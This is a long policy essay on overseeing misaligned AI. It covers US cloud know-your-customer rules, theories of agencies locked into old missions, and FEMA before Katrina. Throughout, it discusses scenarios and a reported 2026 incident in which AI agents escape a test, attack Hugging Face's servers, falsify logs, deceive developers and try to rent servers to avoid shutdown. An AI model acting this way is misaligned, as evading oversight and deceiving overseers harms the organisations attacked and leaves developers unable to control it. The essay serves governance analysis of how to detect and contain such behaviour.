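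The idea of know-your-customer rules reached computing through cybersecurity. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to others before investigators could trace them. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

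### The 2024 proposal

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule. The rule covers American companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, and it also applies to free trials.

A provider would collect each applicant's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would not have to verify the customer and its owners if they were all American, a category that includes anyone located in the United States. It would have to check a foreign customer's details until it had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If it could not form that belief, it would follow a written plan for refusing, restricting or closing the account. It would keep the identity records for at least two years after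 the account closed or was last used.

Providers would also have 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could have capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of computing operations, give the start and end dates, and describe how the customer protects the model's weights. Commerce left the technical thresholds for later.

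The drafters considered loss of control, since one of their definitions mentions models that could evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". But the report form has no questions about how a model behaves, so the government would learn whether anyone had stolen a customer's weights in the past four years but not whether the model had tried to escape.

The proposal's closest equivalent to a bank's suspicious-activity report was also mostly optional. A provider could ask to skip the identity checks if it ran an approved programme for detecting "red flags" (signs of malicious cyber activity). Commerce asked for comments on whether to require all providers to report red flags. That requirement might have covered misaligned agents, because the proposal defined malicious cyber activity by its intended effect on computer systems and didn't mention a human attacker.

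### Where the rule stands

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. Commerce's plans for it since then are unclear. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The identity checks for foreign customers are based on Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect. Commerce withdrew a separate draft rule on chip exports in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

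Congress has considered restricting remote access more than checking customers' identities. A July 2023 bill would have stopped American companies from supporting remote use of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let the Commerce Department require licences for using restricted technology over the internet. The Senate did not pass it that year, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

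California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to the rules needed against misalignment. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's models.

### What a cloud company can see

Three months before Commerce published its proposal, Egan and Heim had suggested a scheme that would cover fewer customers but check them more strictly. It would apply above roughly the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Above that threshold, a provider would identify the customer's directors and owners, ask what the computing power was for, and monitor for use that didn't match the stated purpose. The provider would report customers with certain high-risk traits, and the government could order it to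 pause or stop the service.

The provider could apply the threshold without reading the customer's data. It could estimate total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran, and the share of their capacity in use. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have most of these figures. Large orders also usually go through a sales team, which gives the provider time to run checks before training begins.

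*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed this into a broader argument that cloud companies could act as intermediaries for regulators, as airlines do when they check passengers' identities. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what developers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. This would be easier for a government than supervising every AI project itself, because a few large companies own most of the necessary computers.

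The table gives their 2024 assessment of what providers could find out.

| What a regulator might ask | Could the provider answer? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, with careful checks on large customers |
| How much computing power did a large job use? | Yes |
| Is the customer training a large model or running one? | Probably |
| What data or safety tests did the customer use? | Not without access to its code or data |
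| Is a particular model behaving dangerously? | Not without access to its code or data |

A cloud provider can tell that a customer is training a very large model, but not whether the model is lying to its developer. Confidential computing uses secure hardware to prove chosen facts about a job while hiding the rest. It might eventually let a customer prove that it ran a particular safety test, but the developer would still have to choose a test that could detect the problem.

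### A foreign group training a dangerous model

Suppose a foreign group rents thousands of chips to train a model that can help design weapons. The proposed rule suits this kind of misuse well. The provider would see the group's name, owners, payments, internet addresses and order size. It could refuse an account to a group it could not identify, and it would report the training run if the model met the definition.

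The rule has gaps even here. The reporting duty covers models that are useful for cyberattacks, so a model good only at biology might not count. Egan and Heim also warn that some specialised models need little computing power but still raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

Reporting the run would not stop it either. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider halt a foreign customer's training because somebody might misuse the model later. The Commerce Department could restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but a new group might have no such record. Officials would have to act on the report under some other legal authority, such as export controls.

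### A misaligned model in its developer's data centre

The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider, so it doesn't cover a developer that trains a misaligned model on its own computers. Renting computers would change little for an American developer, because the proposal exempts American customers.

Egan and Heim's paper and the later one both argue that oversight should be able to reach in-house computing. But even complete usage records would probably look normal if a model were misaligned, because a model that falsifies its logs can use the same chips for the same number of hours as one that doesn't. A company's cloud division would also have to report on the company's own AI division, so it would hardly be an independent check.

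The one benefit of in-house reporting would be that the government would learn that an unreleased model exists. Unlike access under the voluntary testing framework of 2026, a report triggered by computing power would not depend on the developer's release plans. Biden's order required developers to report large training runs themselves, until Trump revoked it.

Restoring such a duty would take more than a small change to the cloud rule. The rule relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president respond to threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. An American model that deceives its American developer is not that kind of threat. This mission lock-in is written into the law, so hiring different staff at Commerce would not change it. Biden used another law, the Defense Production Act, for the domestic reports.

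### An agent on someone else's machines

If the victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face rented its servers, the cloud provider would see a known, paying customer whose machines had started behaving oddly. An identity check would confirm who the customer was but reveal nothing about the intruder. The provider's ordinary security staff might notice the odd behaviour, warn the victim, and isolate the affected machines.

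Identity records could be more useful for tracing an attack to its source. If the agent were working from a rented server, the provider could match the server's internet address to a customer and find the responsible developer. Trump's 2021 order was meant to make such tracing easier. Tracing would work whether a person or an agent had launched the attack. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. A quick trace might have shortened that delay.

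The American exemption weakens this benefit too. The proposal would not require a cloud provider to keep identity records for an American developer, though the provider would normally have the developer's name from billing. If an agent ran in its developer's own data centre, there would be no cloud customer to look up, and investigators would have to rely on ordinary network records.

### An agent opening its own account

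An agent might also try to rent a server, perhaps to run a copy of its model where its developer could not switch it off. Egan and Heim mention this in a footnote and argue that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. Under Commerce's proposal, a customer must be an individual or an organisation, so an agent that applied honestly would not qualify.

The provider would see an application with contact and payment details. It could refuse the account, limit what the applicant could do while it checked those details, or close the account later. Closing the account would stop that copy of the model without anyone having to prove that it was misaligned. Some illegitimate applicants will still get through the identity checks.

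This case shows a drawback of limiting checks to the biggest customers. An agent trying to establish itself on a cloud service might need only one small server, and even running a copy of a large model takes far less computing power than training it. Both would fall well below Egan and Heim's threshold. Commerce's broader rule would at least require the provider to ask who was applying. Egan and Heim suggest combining the two approaches, with light checks for all cloud accounts and detailed ones for the largest training projects. The light checks may be more valuable for addressing misalignment.

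### Three additions

The easiest improvement would be for providers and large AI developers to exchange emergency contacts who are available at any hour and have authority to stop a job. The proposal already requires each provider to name a person responsible for its identity programme, but that person might be a compliance manager who works office hours. A similar emergency contact at Services Australia might have saved days after OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal.

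Records of workloads would help investigators after an escape. A provider could keep a history of which machines a customer used, when they ran, how they communicated and how much data they exchanged with the outside. Heim and colleagues note that providers already collect much of this information. The history could show when a supposedly isolated test began sending data out, though not what an agent wrote or why. OpenAI's repair destroyed the agents' first message board, but a developer's repair could not destroy this record because the provider, a separate company, would hold it.

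A duty to shut agents off is harder to design. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought a provider could easily close an account but could not single out a model without access to the customer's code or data. Closing a developer's whole account because of one agent could cut off a hospital that uses the developer's other models. The developer could partly solve this by labelling each test environment so that the provider knows which machines to isolate. When it isolates them, the provider should preserve their contents for investigators.

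### Privacy and cost

*A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), an alert from the law firm Wiley, warned that the first order could make it easier for the government to monitor people who use internet services. Commerce later left national identification numbers out of its proposal, but it did so because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. Collecting names and payment details from every foreign customer would still affect many people who have nothing to do with AI.

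Workload records could also reveal a company's research plans. Keeping them only for the largest AI projects would leave most individuals out of the system, and providers could hold the details until an investigator had legal grounds to request them. Letting providers read customers' code and conversations to look for misalignment would go too far. Heim and colleagues call such routine access unacceptable, and developers can monitor their own agents without exposing this material to another company.

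The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that identity checks are costly, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse on a large scale. It urged the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Small firms have a direct interest in the outcome, and i2Coalition, a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized companies, also filed comments (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024).

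Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services, and its estimate of the number of firms affected ran from 25 to 1,837. The average cost per firm would be about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. That is trivial for a company that rents out the chips for a frontier model, but it could hurt a small reseller. Commerce could not quantify the benefits.

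The Chamber's doubts about effectiveness apply more strongly to misalignment than to hacking, because the customer's identity is usually already known when a developer's own agent misbehaves. The rule's full cost would be hard to justify for misalignment alone. Keeping emergency contacts and workload records for a few large developers would cost much less and fit the problem better.

### The five questions for cloud checks

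A new account, a large order or a suspicious payment triggers know-your-customer checks, but an AI agent's lie to its developer would not, unless it also led to unusual network traffic or an attempt to rent a server.

Cloud providers can see their customers' identities, bills and basic technical data. The Commerce Department can inspect the providers' customer identification programmes and ask follow-up questions about a reported training run. The proposed rule doesn't let either of them look inside an American developer's own data centre.

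The staff would mostly know about fraud and compliance. In its cost estimates, Commerce assigns the work to operations managers and lawyers, and allows an average of 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and about as long to report a training run. That may be enough time to copy details from a contract, but it isn't enough to assess a model's behaviour.

Providers can refuse customers and cut off service within minutes. The government's powers are slower and apply mainly to foreigners. If Commerce banned a foreign customer, the text of the proposed rule would give providers 180 days to comply, though the rule's introduction gives 30. Either period is longer than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which took less than a week. Commerce could fine a provider that ignored the rule, but it could not use the rule to make a developer hand over its agents' logs.

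Cloud companies make money by renting out computers, and some of their largest customers are AI developers they have invested in, so they have little reason to accuse those customers of losing control of a model. The office that would run the scheme has been part of BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, since 2022. Its success would probably be measured by how many foreign hackers it identified, and finding a misaligned American model would not add to that number.

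## Why agencies fit new problems into old missions

The law behind Commerce's cloud proposal prevents the proposal from covering a misaligned American model. But staff in many agencies treat a new problem as a version of the old one even when the law would let them do otherwise. Scholars have proposed several explanations, and the remedy depends on which is right. For example, training can fix a lack of skill, but it won't change a statute or a president's reasons for reorganising an agency.

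### Tasks and culture

Wilson (1989), who studied American bureaucracies from prisons to the Forest Service, argues that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. An official goal such as "protect workers" is too vague to guide an inspector's daily work, so staff settle on tasks they can do and over time come to see those tasks as the mission.

One of Wilson's examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces a 1970 law meant to prevent both injuries and diseases at work. Its inspectors concentrated on injuries. When a worker falls from a platform with no railing, an inspector can see the cause, the harm and the remedy, but when a chemical plant worker develops cancer after fifteen years, experts can dispute all three. Evidence of misalignment is more like the cancer case, because a log falsified by one model may matter mainly for what it suggests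 about a later model.

A strong sense of mission also makes staff reluctant to take on unfamiliar work. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, which would have exposed its agents to bribes and threatened its reputation for honesty. The bureau took up drug cases only in 1982, ten years after Hoover's death. An agency that merely wanted a bigger budget would have welcomed them. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) quotes Wilson's objection to such simple accounts of officials' motives: "Government agencies are not billiard balls". In *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, Kettl (2012) also finds practical advice in Wilson's work, which warns administrators that a narrow vision can undermine an agency's mission.

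### Routines

The political scientist Graham Allison made routines central to his well-known study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Standard procedures let hundreds of people act together without working out each case from scratch. But they also mean that an organisation tends to respond to an unfamiliar problem with whatever it has already rehearsed.

In Allison's account, President Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether a small "surgical" air strike could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force already had plans for attacking the island, and it proposed as many as 500 sorties against missile sites, airports and storage depots. Its planners had dismissed a smaller strike without studying it because they labeled the missiles "mobile". Civilian experts later found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, but by then Kennedy had chosen a blockade. California's spokesperson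 similarly labeled the Hugging Face attack a cybersecurity incident.

Allison also shows why extra staff may not help. In 1940 General George Marshall asked the US Army's intelligence division to set up a branch for evaluating information. The division grew, but most of the new people joined its existing work against spies and subversives, and the division was still almost entirely occupied with that work at the end of 1941.

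Later scholars have criticised this work heavily. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, concluded that the models need substantial reformulation, and Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that the 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis. The narrower claim that rehearsed procedures limit what an agency can offer at short notice is easier to defend. Such procedures can also be exactly what the agency needs, as with the cybersecurity procedures behind the federal guidance on control incidents.

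### The competency trap

Practice can make a poor method look better than a good one. Levitt and March (1988) call this a competency trap in *Organizational Learning*, and use software as one example. An office that has used one program for years will work faster in it than in a better program it has barely tried. The good results lead the office to use the old program even more, so it never gets enough practice with the new one to make switching worthwhile.

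They also describe research on aircraft factories, where the labour needed to build the *n*th airframe was roughly *C* × *n*^(−*a*). Here *C* is the labour needed for the first airframe, and *a* measures how quickly that labour falls as the factory builds more. The same formula can illustrate a trap. Suppose a team investigates suspicious behaviour by AI agents. Its old method, searching for known patterns of attack, took 100 hours for the first case, with *a* = 1/5. A new method, reading each agent's reasoning alongside its actions, takes 80 hours for the first case, with *a* = 1/3. The new method takes less time for the first case and improves faster, but the team has already done 32 cases the old way.

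| Next cases | Hours with the old method | Hours with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 80 |
| 4th | 49 | 50 |
| 5th | 49 | 47 |
| 12th | 47 | 35 |

A manager who tries the new method once will see that it took 80 hours, compared with 50 for the old one, and go back to the old one. Staying with the new method would lose about 52 hours over the first four cases and recover them by the twelfth. If the team had used the new method from the beginning, its next case would take only about 25 hours.

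The trap is worse when cases are rare, because a team with two misalignment cases a year would need six years to reach its twelfth. Levitt and March say that an organisation is more likely to escape it if the new method is much better or if staff learn it quickly. The risk is greatest where later methods keep improving on earlier ones, as they do in AI testing.

### Increasing returns

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) explains path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance that the second is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second is red too, the chance for the third is 3/4. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more barely changes the mixture. Nobody can predict the final proportions at the start,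 but the early draws largely determine them.

The economist Brian Arthur identified four conditions that make a technology behave like this, and Pierson argues that institutions often meet them. Starting up is expensive, people improve with practice, people benefit from doing what others do, and they back the option they expect others to choose. All four could apply to a testing institute. It pays for secure laboratories and hires specialists, who get better at their work. Foreign partners adopt its tests, and developers then prepare their safety reports with those tests in mind.

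Pierson's evidence from politics includes Theda Skocpol's historical work. Skocpol identified 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a very large share of the population, usually more than 1%. At the end of the 1990s, 26 were still above that threshold, and 16 of those had reached it by the 1940s.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that markets seldom leave a correctable mistake in place, because investors can support a better product through its early losses. Pierson thinks this objection has some merit for firms but little relevance to public institutions. Agencies rarely lose "customers" to rivals, and elected officials face the drawbacks of a change now, while their successors often get the benefits. The National Academies likewise list market competition first among the advantages that help firms adapt more easily than agencies. In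 the example of the investigators, a minister facing an election might not be willing to fund the 52 lost hours, though an investor would be.

Governments do have one advantage over markets: they can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of the metric system, where the main difficulty was getting people to change at the same time. Adopting a shared definition of a control incident is the same kind of problem, so a government could solve it with a rule, though a rule could not produce people who know how to read an agent's logs.

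### Layering, conversion and drift

These theories explain stability better than change. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) classifies the ways institutions change gradually without anyone abolishing them.

*Characterising institutional change* (2011) describes layering as attaching new elements to an existing institution, which can gradually alter its status and structure. France, for example, built its social insurance on workers' contributions and later added a minimum income funded by taxes. Britain's AISI similarly added propensity tests to its misuse tests. A new layer may grow until it changes the whole institution, or it may stay small and be the first thing cut when money is short.

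Conversion means using an existing institution for a new purpose. French officials who had directed industrial investment turned to softening the effects of market reforms on workers. California's Attorney General is attempting conversion by applying an 1872 nuisance statute to AI agents.

Drift happens when rules stay the same while the world around them changes. American social programmes kept much of their formal structure as families faced new risks that the programmes did not cover. The EU's definition of a serious incident may be drifting too, since it covers less of the danger if the most worrying behaviour happens in models that are not on the market. Drift is easy to miss because it can happen without a legislative vote or any other decision that people could report or oppose.

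Conversion is the scaffolding effect at its most useful, while drift is what mission lock-in looks like from outside. Layering could lead to either.

### Reorganising after a crisis

A crisis can break agencies' old routines, but the reorganisation that follows may serve purposes unrelated to the crisis. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved 22 agencies, including the disaster agency FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security. In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue that presidents pursue such reorganisations partly to gain control over agencies' work, including work not directly connected to the stated purpose. They see the same motive in Franklin Roosevelt's Federal Security Agency and Jimmy Carter's Department of Energy.

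The US Coast Guard is an example of how quickly an agency can change direction, and how this can limit its other work. After the September 11 attacks, port security rose from less than 2% of its activities to 56%, according to Stubbs (2002), in *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard For Success*. The Coast Guard already had the boats, crews and legal powers. But it also enforced environmental and safety rules, and Cuéllar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, describes how new missions and budget changes constrained that work. Legislators from both parties had foreseen this problem and tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the Department of Homeland Security.

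Anyone judging a reorganisation of AI oversight should ask who gains control and which existing work will lose staff. After an AI escape, a president might move a testing centre into an intelligence agency so that the centre's staff can see classified evidence. The move could also stop the centre from publishing, which might suit a president who dislikes its findings.

An agency's internal structure matters too. *Organizing attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) theorises that how agencies organise attention affects how they respond when policymakers demand new priorities. For example, an institute with a permanent misalignment team would probably continue some work on misalignment even if ministers suddenly demanded more research on bioweapons. If the director had to approve every project, the institute might change direction faster but neglect whatever the director had no time for. Researchers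 are still studying such effects. *Organisation, information processing, and policy change in US federal bureaucracies* (Workman, Robinson and Bark, 2024) uses newly collected data on agencies' regulatory agendas to examine how organisational form shapes policy change.

### The polio foundation

The best-known successful change of mission was made by a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. President Roosevelt founded it in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers raised money for it. On April 12, 1955, Jonas Salk's vaccine was declared effective. The foundation had a national organisation but would soon have little polio to fight.

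The sociologist David Sills studied March of Dimes volunteers for his 1957 book, *The Volunteers*. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the book's question as what happens to people's energy and devotion once they have finished the job. Sills found that many volunteers had joined out of general civic feeling, not because polio had affected their families, so they might stay for another cause. He used the term "succession of goals" to mean adopting a new aim after achieving an old one.

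The book came out before the foundation had settled on its new mission, so it is evidence of readiness to change, not of the result. According to an interview with the health campaigner Mary Lasker in Columbia University's oral history collection, O'Connor at first spoke of mental health. He then chose arthritis and birth defects. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* explains that the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support when it initially broadened its mission, and recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects. Vigue (2022), in *March of Dimes begins*, dates the shift to 1958. The foundation took the name March of Dimes in 1979.

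This history is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an institution, but the foundation had unusual advantages. Vaccination freed its money and staff, whereas every organization that might take up misalignment still has to deal with AI misuse. The foundation was a charity, so it could choose its own mission, and donors quickly showed it that its first choice of a new one was a mistake. Its volunteers could raise money to fight birth defects in much the same way as they had for polio, but a biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge would have more to learn before studying deception.

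### When reuse should work

The theories and cases suggest five conditions that an outsider can check before a crisis.

| Condition | What to check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | How much of a normal week's work would stay the same | Staff have the right subject in their titles but need new skills |
| Slack resources | Whether people and money are free for learning | The old problem already takes the whole budget |
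| Outside constituency | Who would notice neglect and be able to do something about it | Only the agency's own specialists care |
| Measurable results | What the agency could report each year | Its only evidence of success is that no disaster happened |
| Legal room | Whether staff can act without a new law | The statute names the old problem or the old kind of harm |

Shared tasks and legal room are probably close to essential. An agency that lacks both needs a new capacity and a new mandate, so reusing it saves little more than the cost of an office. The other three conditions should affect how long a change takes and whether it lasts. If an agency took up a new problem well and kept at it for years without any of those three, that would be good evidence against this list.

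An agency needs enough slack to cover its losses while it learns, like the 52 hours in the earlier example. The Coast Guard had little slack, so its new work displaced some of its old work. The US testing centre at NIST has so little money that it would probably have to cut other work to study misalignment in depth.

Action against misuse has an obvious constituency that includes police forces, banks and defence ministries. Until the summer of 2026, the constituency for action against misalignment was mostly researchers. It now includes companies whose servers AI agents have attacked, and they can complain to legislators in a way that no one would over a sealed laboratory test.

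An agency that guards against rare disasters will have a good record in most years whatever it does, so its record is a poor measure of whether its methods work. It may credit its own routines for success that something else caused, which Levitt and March call "superstitious learning". It could get a better measure by having one team plant hidden misbehaviour in a model and counting how often another team finds it.

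Lawmakers sometimes leave agencies little legal room on purpose. Pierson cites the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that politicians who expect to lose power design agencies that their opponents will find hard to redirect, even if this also limits what they can do themselves. California's emergency office cannot expand SB 53's definition of an incident. By contrast, officials have renamed NIST's centre twice without a new statute, and they could also add misalignment to its mission or remove it without one.

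### Old theories and young institutes

Most of this evidence comes from agencies that were decades old. AISI and the American centre were both founded in 2023, so lock-in might seem unlikely after three years.

An institute's age may be a poor guide to how fixed its habits are. Levitt and March report that in most studies of manufacturing, accumulated production explained more of the improvement than time did. A testing team can run thousands of trials in a few months, so it could develop fixed habits quickly. AISI was less than three years old when its staff let agents onto the open internet, relying on an assumption that had suited weaker models.

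The new bodies also work inside older agencies. The American centre took on NIST's concern with accurate measurement, and California assigned incident reporting to an office that prepares for emergencies. Wilson's account of culture probably applies fully to these older agencies, even where the AI team is new.

Some features of the institutes have no good equivalent in the older cases. Many of their staff came from AI companies and research groups where people already worried about misalignment, so their interests may be broader than the official mission. The institutes also depend on developers' permission to examine models. And the technology changes so quickly that a team may have to abandon a method before getting good at it, which is a different problem from lock-in.

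Pierson's urn model suggests that institutions are easiest to change early, when each decision still has a large effect. NIST's draft guide to measuring uplift, a misuse question, is still open for comment. If developers and foreign institutes organise their testing around it, a later standard for measuring deception will have to compete for the same staff and computing time.

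## FEMA after 2001 and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. In 1993 it began using staff and equipment meant for nuclear war to deal with hurricanes and floods, a good example of the scaffolding effect. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved FEMA into a new department that concentrated on terrorism. FEMA's response failed badly when Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Many emergency managers blamed the department's focus on terrorism, which would make Katrina a case of mission lock-in, but the official inquiries found several other causes.

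### From nuclear war to all hazards

All-hazards planning grew out of civil defence, the Cold War programme for protecting civilians from nuclear attack. Civil-defence offices had sirens, shelters and radios that could also help in a tornado, and during the 1970s the federal government let states use some civil-defence money for natural disasters. Planners developed this into the general all-hazards method, in which an agency prepares for the tasks most emergencies share, such as evacuating and sheltering people, and adds special plans for dangers like radiation. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging five organisations, including the Defense Department's civil-defence agency and the office that handled disaster aid.

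Through the 1980s FEMA still spent much of its money and staff time on nuclear war. It had vehicles with generators and long-range communications equipment so that officials could keep governing after an attack, but it made limited use of them when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. Three days after landfall, Dade County's emergency director asked on television where the cavalry was. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House committee's report on Katrina, cites a 1993 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that help was slow to reach Florida but reached Kauai, Hawaii, faster after Hurricane Iniki the next month, because FEMA sent supplies there before local officials asked for them.

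*The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, quotes a National Academy of Public Administration study of Hurricane Andrew. The study called FEMA "a patient in triage" and suggested abolishing the agency if the main reforms proved impossible.

President Clinton then appointed James Lee Witt, who had run the emergency office in Arkansas, to head FEMA. Witt reorganised the agency to deal with all hazards and made its nuclear-war equipment available for natural disasters. In 1994 Congress repealed the separate civil-defence law and moved what remained of it into the general disaster law. The National Academy's follow-up study that year called Witt's appointment the "greatest plus" for FEMA, and a later study at George Mason University found major improvements in performance and cost.

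The collapse of the Soviet Union made this change easier, because civil defence then needed fewer people and less money. Salk's vaccine had similarly reduced what the polio foundation needed for its original work. The equipment also suited its new purpose, since a truck with a satellite link is as useful after a hurricane as after a bomb.

### The move into Homeland Security

In March 2001, six months before the September 11 attacks, a national commission proposed building a homeland security agency around FEMA. But when FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2003, it began to lose its work helping states prepare for disasters, such as funding their plans and exercises.

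President Bush had wanted FEMA to manage all preparedness for terrorism. Congress instead gave much of it to the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which came from the Justice Department and had close ties to the police. In January 2004 Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to that office. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, had warned Ridge that this would "shatter agency morale" and separate the people who planned for disasters from those who responded to them. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced in July 2005 that FEMA would lose its remaining preparedness work, but this took effect only in October, so it could not have caused the failures after Katrina struck in August.

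FEMA, an agency of about 2,500 people, also lost 448 positions to other parts of DHS in 2003, according to budget figures in *A Failure of Initiative*. Disaster specialists probably held few of these positions, because 200 were in the inspector general's office, which carries out audits and investigations, and a fund for shared services paid for another 206.

The size of the budget cuts is disputed. Brown testified that DHS had taken $77.9 million from FEMA over three years, which he described as a 14.8% cut in its discretionary budget. The department's finance chief, Andrew Maner, answered that some of this money was left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics and some had moved to other offices along with the work it funded. He conceded that DHS had taken $25 million from FEMA's base budget.

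The decline of FEMA's national emergency response teams is better documented. These teams travel to a disaster, set up a joint command with the state, and direct federal help. Each had 125 to 175 members after the 2001 attacks but about 25 by the time of Katrina. In June 2004 FEMA's senior field officers warned Brown that the teams were unprepared because they had no money for training, exercises or equipment. The team that went to New Orleans had never trained together. These teams would also have responded to a terrorist attack, so their decline suggests that DHS was neglecting disaster response in general, not just its response to storms.

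### Grants, boats and fifteen scenarios

Grants to states and cities from the Office for Domestic Preparedness grew from about $91 million in 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003, according to a February 2005 GAO report. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), published that July, examined how DHS divided its money between terrorism and other hazards. For 2005, Congress had given almost $2.4 billion to the three largest programmes, all focused on terrorism, and about $960 million to all-hazards programmes.

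DHS also based its national preparedness goal on 15 imagined emergencies: 12 terrorist attacks, an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials said they had chosen scenarios by consequence rather than likelihood, and had left out floods and industrial accidents because responders already knew how to handle them. Leaving out familiar emergencies is a reasonable way to find gaps, but it assumes that existing skills will last without much attention. An AI institute would make the same assumption if it moved its staff from testing models for weapons risks to working on misalignment.

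In April 2005, Dave Liebersbach, the president of the state emergency managers' association, told Congress that FEMA had coped with the previous year's hurricanes because of programmes that predated DHS. He predicted that the agency would fail if the same storms came five years later.

The best defence of the terrorism money is that much of what it bought was useful in any disaster. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list applied to both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The other six were the protection of critical infrastructure and five kinds of prevention, such as gathering intelligence. In 2004 the grants paid for over $1 billion of equipment with multiple uses, including $925 million of communications equipment and $140 million of chemical protection suits.

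Local officials had a different experience. New Orleans's security director, Terry Ebbert, asked for grant money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for police and firefighters to use in flood rescues, but was refused. Alabama took part in about 50 exercises a year, and federal rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism. GAO asked emergency departments whether they agreed that the training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. Of the 39 that answered, 31 disagreed, though GAO did not choose a representative sample.

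Even the communications equipment probably helped less in Katrina than one would expect from its cost. It was mainly meant to let different agencies talk to one another, but the White House review of Katrina found that the storm had knocked out the local communications system for a time. Chertoff testified that the problem was "basic operability".

Counterterrorism money therefore helped most where terrorism planners and flood planners wanted the same things. Both want radios, but someone preparing for bombs and poison gas has little reason to buy boats. The Alabama exercises were probably a better use of the money than they sound, because people can practise evacuating whether the imagined cause is a chemical attack or a storm.

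### Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and in 1998 Hurricane Georges narrowly missed the city. In August 2000 Louisiana asked FEMA to pay for a plan for a direct hit. According to *Hurricane Pam*, another chapter of the Senate's report, FEMA did not respond at the time. A contractor began collecting information in 2001, but the work kept stopping because of budget problems, disagreements over its scope, and the reassignment of FEMA staff to homeland security. The shift toward terrorism explains only part of this delay, because its first year came before the September 11 attacks.

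FEMA finally found money for the plan in 2004, but planners had only six weeks to prepare. They used an exercise to write the plan, rather than to test a finished one as is usual. For eight days in July, more than 300 officials worked through an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans, killed more than 60,000 people, and left hundreds of thousands needing evacuation after landfall. They produced a 120-page draft. The organisers had left evacuation before landfall out of the exercise to save money, and other plans supposedly covered it.

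FEMA then postponed a follow-up workshop in September because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The Senate committee pointed out that Louisiana could have paid. At a July 2005 workshop on transport, participants judged that the planning for moving people was less than 10% complete. Their timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged for them. A workshop on medical care ended on August 24, five days before Katrina.

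Responders still used parts of the unfinished plan. Rescue crews took thousands of people from the water to the nearest high ground, where vehicles were supposed to pick them up and take them to medical centres. Many then waited for days without food or water because there were no vehicles. The exercise had identified the need for buses, but nobody had a clear duty to provide them. Similarly, the American testing centre at NIST could find strong evidence of misalignment that nobody has a clear duty to act on.

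### Four decisions before and after landfall

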